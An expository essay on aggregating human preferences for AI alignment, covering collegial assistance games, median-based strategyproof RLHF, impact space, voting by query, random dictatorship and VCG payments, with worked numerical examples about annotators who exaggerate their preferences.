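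A large enough s removes the incentive to exaggerate. Fickinger and colleagues call a game *collegial* if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions. Suppose all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. A misleading demonstration reduces the person's own reward by at least one point, which counts s times, and the robot can add at most M in return. If s is greater than M, honesty is therefore the best strategy whatever the others do. Their condition uses the maximum reward for a single action, but in a task with many steps, M has to be the maximum reward for the whole task. For rewards that aren't whole numbers, s must be greater than M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best.

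Ana's best option beats her next best by 3 points out of a range of 10, so any s above 3.3 is enough to make her honest. For Ben, whose gap is 6 points out of 10, any s above 1.7 is enough. These thresholds are the same in any units, because rescaling a person's utility changes the range and the gap by the same factor. Making people honest in this way therefore doesn't require comparing Ana's utility with Ben's.

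Smaller stakes also help to discourage manipulation. Suppose three people vote for A, B or C, with ties settled by a random draw, and one of the others has voted for B and the other for C. If Ana votes for A, the three-way tie is worth 5.7 to her. If she votes for B, B wins, which is worth 7, so she has a reason not to vote for her favourite. But if she votes by taking B for herself, with s equal to 1, she gives up 3 points to gain 1.3. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, in this kind of vote, raising s from 0 to 1 reduces the share of utility functions that allow manipulation from a third to a ninth.

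That calculation assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. An earlier version of the work, also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, makes the same assumption in a "bandit" game, where people pull levers whose payoffs they know and the robot then commits to one lever. If each person's worst option counts as 0, Ana's values for A, B and C become 0.59, 0.41 and 0, and Ben's become 0, 0.29 and 0.71. The totals are 0.59, 0.70 and 0.71, so C narrowly beats B. Making everyone's total equal is another way of imposing an exchange rate, and here it favours Ben.

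Honest demonstrations also reveal only each person's favourite. Ana does A, Ben does C, and the robot never learns that B is a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose letting people act in turn and rewarding them only for actions they haven't taken before. People prefer earlier rewards, so they go through their options in order of preference. A first choice scores 1, a second 1/2 and a third 1/3. The robot picks uniformly at random half the time, and otherwise with probability proportional to the scores.

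This mechanism's distortion grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of options. But for Ana and Ben, A and C each score 1.33 and B scores 1, so B is the least likely choice, at about 30%. The robot has learned both people's true rankings, but a ranking doesn't show how good a second choice is.

The collegial condition is also hard to meet. If a robot watches people for an afternoon and then works for them for years, its later actions will matter far more to them than the demonstration. Annotators who compare chatbot responses are even less likely to meet the condition, since they usually gain or lose nothing by marking one response instead of another.

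### The median of individual estimates

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how a developer can deal with such annotators without paying them. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that people may answer comparisons as if they had different weights.

Existing methods for several parties are easy to manipulate. Suppose response *a* scores 0.5 on each of two features, and response *b* scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. One labeler values only the first feature and the other only the second, so *a* has the higher total reward, 1 to 0.75. If the first labeler falsely reports a weight of −1 on the second feature, the reported totals become 0.5 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*. The system then chooses *b*, and her true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar false report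 works against the max-min rule.

One dishonest person can greatly reduce the group's total reward, even if the method limits how strong a preference can be. Suppose nine people want response *a*, each with a ninth of the maximum strength. A tenth gets nothing from *a* and a tiny benefit from response *b*, which also has plenty of a feature that nobody cares about. By claiming to value that feature at the maximum strength, the tenth person can outweigh the other nine, and the total reward falls almost to zero. The limit gives little protection here because the honest people's preferences are far below it.

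Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, with k labelers and no further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest achievable average reward. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favourite worth 1, and all of them value the same second choice at 0.99. The second choice averages 0.99, while any one person's favourite averages about 0.1.

(The published proof overlooks some rules that use chance. Drawing a labeler and tossing a coin between their top two responses is strategyproof, and it gives this group more than half of the best average. The limit still holds in the worst case, because the shared choice could come below many private favourites in everyone's ranking.)

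To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues use medians:

- *Separate estimates.* The system fits a Bradley–Terry model to each labeler's own comparisons and works out a range of weights that probably contains the true ones.
- *A median for each feature.* It takes the median weight across labelers, one feature at a time.
- *A cautious choice.* It picks the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within those ranges.

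Suppose five labelers give brevity weights of −3, −2, −1, 1 and 4, and the 4 is Ben's. The average is −0.2 and the median is −1. If Ben reports 40 instead, the average rises to 7 and the system starts producing short answers, but the median stays at −1. He could move the median only by reporting a number below −1, which would move it further from the weight he wants.

This argument assumes that the system can set the average amount of each feature in its responses independently of the others, for example by making answers shorter without making them less detailed. The best policy then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight, and as little as possible of the rest. In effect, labelers take a majority vote on each feature. The assumption fails for a choice among A, B and C if the features are the options themselves, because making one option more likely makes the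 others less likely.

With perfect estimates, honesty would be every labeler's best strategy. With n comparisons per labeler and d features, the most anyone can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. This bound also depends on how well each labeler's comparisons cover the policies the system might choose, because a lie could lead to any of them.

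The loss of average reward compared with the best policy is at most of order

√(d/k) + k·√(d/n)

again up to logarithmic factors. The first term comes from using medians in place of averages and the second from estimation error. More labelers reduce the first but increase the second, and the two are equal when n is k³. If we ignore constants, 100 labelers would each have to answer a million comparisons.

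The first term is also too optimistic for lopsided populations. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive it by assuming that extreme weights are rare, but the labelers' median approaches the population's average only if the population's median and average are equal. Suppose 60% of people give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −3. The average is −0.6 and the median is 1, however many labelers take part. Using the median keeps Ben from gaining by exaggerating, but it also ignores a minority's strong preference when that preference is real.

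### Impact space and voting by query

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study how to combine preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. In their model, an AI system answers *queries*, each a choice between two options. As before, a person's utility is a weighted sum of features.

A system's *impact* is how much more of each feature it delivers, on average, than a coin toss would. For each query the system will face, we subtract one half from its probability of choosing the first option, then multiply the result by the difference between the two options' features (first minus second). The impact is the average of these products. To find a person's gain over coin tosses, we multiply each feature's entry in the impact by the weight that person gives the feature, then add the results.

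The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call the *impact space*. People's gains are a complicated function of the system's parameters but a linear function of its impact, so a designer can choose an impact first and then find parameters that produce it. The designer can achieve any impact inside the shape and get as close as they like to any impact on its boundary. A requirement such as "Ben must do at least as well as with coin tosses" is a single linear constraint on the impact.

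For example, suppose the assistant faces the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C equally often. B has the higher sum of original utilities in the first two pairs, and A and C tie in the third. If the assistant tosses a coin for the third pair, Ana gains 0.67 per query and Ben loses 0.33. Choosing C over A 60% of the time instead reduces Ben's loss to zero without changing the total.

That solution uses reported intensities, so Ben can still manipulate it. Under *voting by query*, each person's report counts only as a vote for one option in each query, and an option that everyone votes for is always chosen. Ben votes for C over B whether he values them at 10 and 4 or at 30 and 12, so tripling his report has no effect. Honesty is always a best strategy, because each vote affects only its own query and never makes the option it supports less likely to be chosen. Gibbard's theorems don't rule this out, because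 preferences can't take every possible form when each query has only two options and people's gains add up across queries.

The system can combine the votes by *random dictatorship*, drawing a person with fixed probabilities and choosing as that person would. Ana and Ben disagree about all three pairs, so if each has a 50% chance of being drawn, the system is equally likely to choose either option in a pair. Neither gains anything, and the group loses the small advantage of B. The system doesn't need a separate model for each person, because a single set of parameters can produce the same average gains for everyone, exactly or as closely as the designer likes.

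Ordinary RLHF has a similar effect in this setting. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that training and deployment use the same queries, and that the system chooses each option with the probability the fitted model gives it. Under these assumptions, everyone's expected gain is the same as if the system copied a randomly drawn annotator's answer to each query.

When answers are noisy, exaggeration pays. With a noise parameter β of 0.2, Ben honestly marks C over B about 77% of the time, and he can raise this to 100% by never marking B. But he can't go any further, so this contest has an end, unlike the one under a plain sum. If everyone always marks the option they prefer, and all annotators answer every query equally often, RLHF becomes a random dictatorship with equal chances. The strength of people's preferences then has no influence on the system. (This result doesn't cover training that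 pushes the model towards high scores more strongly than the fitted probabilities do.)

### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

Wojtowicz and colleagues compared these rules using people's real choices in four settings. In the kidney data, people chose which of two patients should receive a transplant. The food data came from people involved with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that decides where to send donations. The Community Alignment dataset contains judgments of language-model responses, and the Moral Machine dataset contains trolley problems in which a vehicle must hit one of two groups.

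The researchers fitted a separate set of weights to each person. The table shows how well these weights predicted choices not used in the fitting. Log loss penalises confident mistakes, and guessing 50% every time would score 0.69.

| Choices about | Features | People in the prediction test | Correct predictions | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 5 | 77 | 87.8% | 0.285 |
| Food donations | 7 | 19 | 79.5% | 0.447 |
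| Language-model responses | 15 | 2,387 | 74.5% | 0.512 |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 200 | 60.1% | 1.005 |

In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good but differed in how much weight they gave them. In the other two datasets, many also disagreed about which features were good. The random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best total in all four, and it lost less where majorities were larger. When the researchers reduced the noise in choices to nearly zero, it also spread gains more evenly than the other rules they tested.

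For language-model responses, the utilitarian rule, RLHF and the random dictatorship each left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. Setting a minimum gain for each person removed those losses but lowered the average, mainly because accommodating a few people's preferences made everyone else worse off. These minimums aren't strategyproof in general, since a person can get extra weight by reporting preferences that make the minimum hard to meet.

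The results are encouraging for rules that ignore intensity, but they depend on using the fitted weights to measure intensity. Each person's weights are measured in units of the noise in that person's own answers. If people who care more also answer less consistently, the fits will understate how much they lose under the random dictatorship. The trolley results deserve the least confidence because the predictions scored worse than always guessing 50%, which suggests that the fitted preferences were too extreme.

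### What ignoring intensity costs

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total utility. The worst cases occur when a majority's weak preference conflicts with a minority's strong one. Suppose nine people prefer restaurant X to Y by 1 point each, and Ben prefers Y by 100 because of an allergy. A random dictatorship chooses X 90% of the time, although Y is better by 91 points in total.

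A designer who accepts Ben's report avoids that loss but may reward a false claim. Suppose Ben really prefers Y by only 1 point. The group then loses 8 points if the designer chooses Y, far less than the 91 it would lose if Ben were honest and the designer ignored him. For a single decision, the designer should accept the report if the chance that Ben is honest is more than about 8%. But if the designer always accepted such claims, everyone would have a reason to make them, and that chance would fall.

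Payments can let the assistant take account of how strongly people prefer each option without having to trust their reports. In a *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, each person pays the amount by which their participation reduces everyone else's total. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 point to both Ana and Ben. Without Ben, the assistant would choose A. If Ben reports honestly, it chooses B, and Ana loses 3 points compared with A. Ben pays $3 and comes out 1 point ahead. If he triples his report, the assistant chooses C, and Ana loses 10 points compared with A. Ben then pays $10 for an option worth 10 points to him, so he gains nothing.

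Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several proposals to use such payments in RLHF, but think they are often impractical. Payments also measure the strength of preferences in dollars, so if Ben has less money than Ana, the assistant may choose A, his worst option, even when both report honestly.
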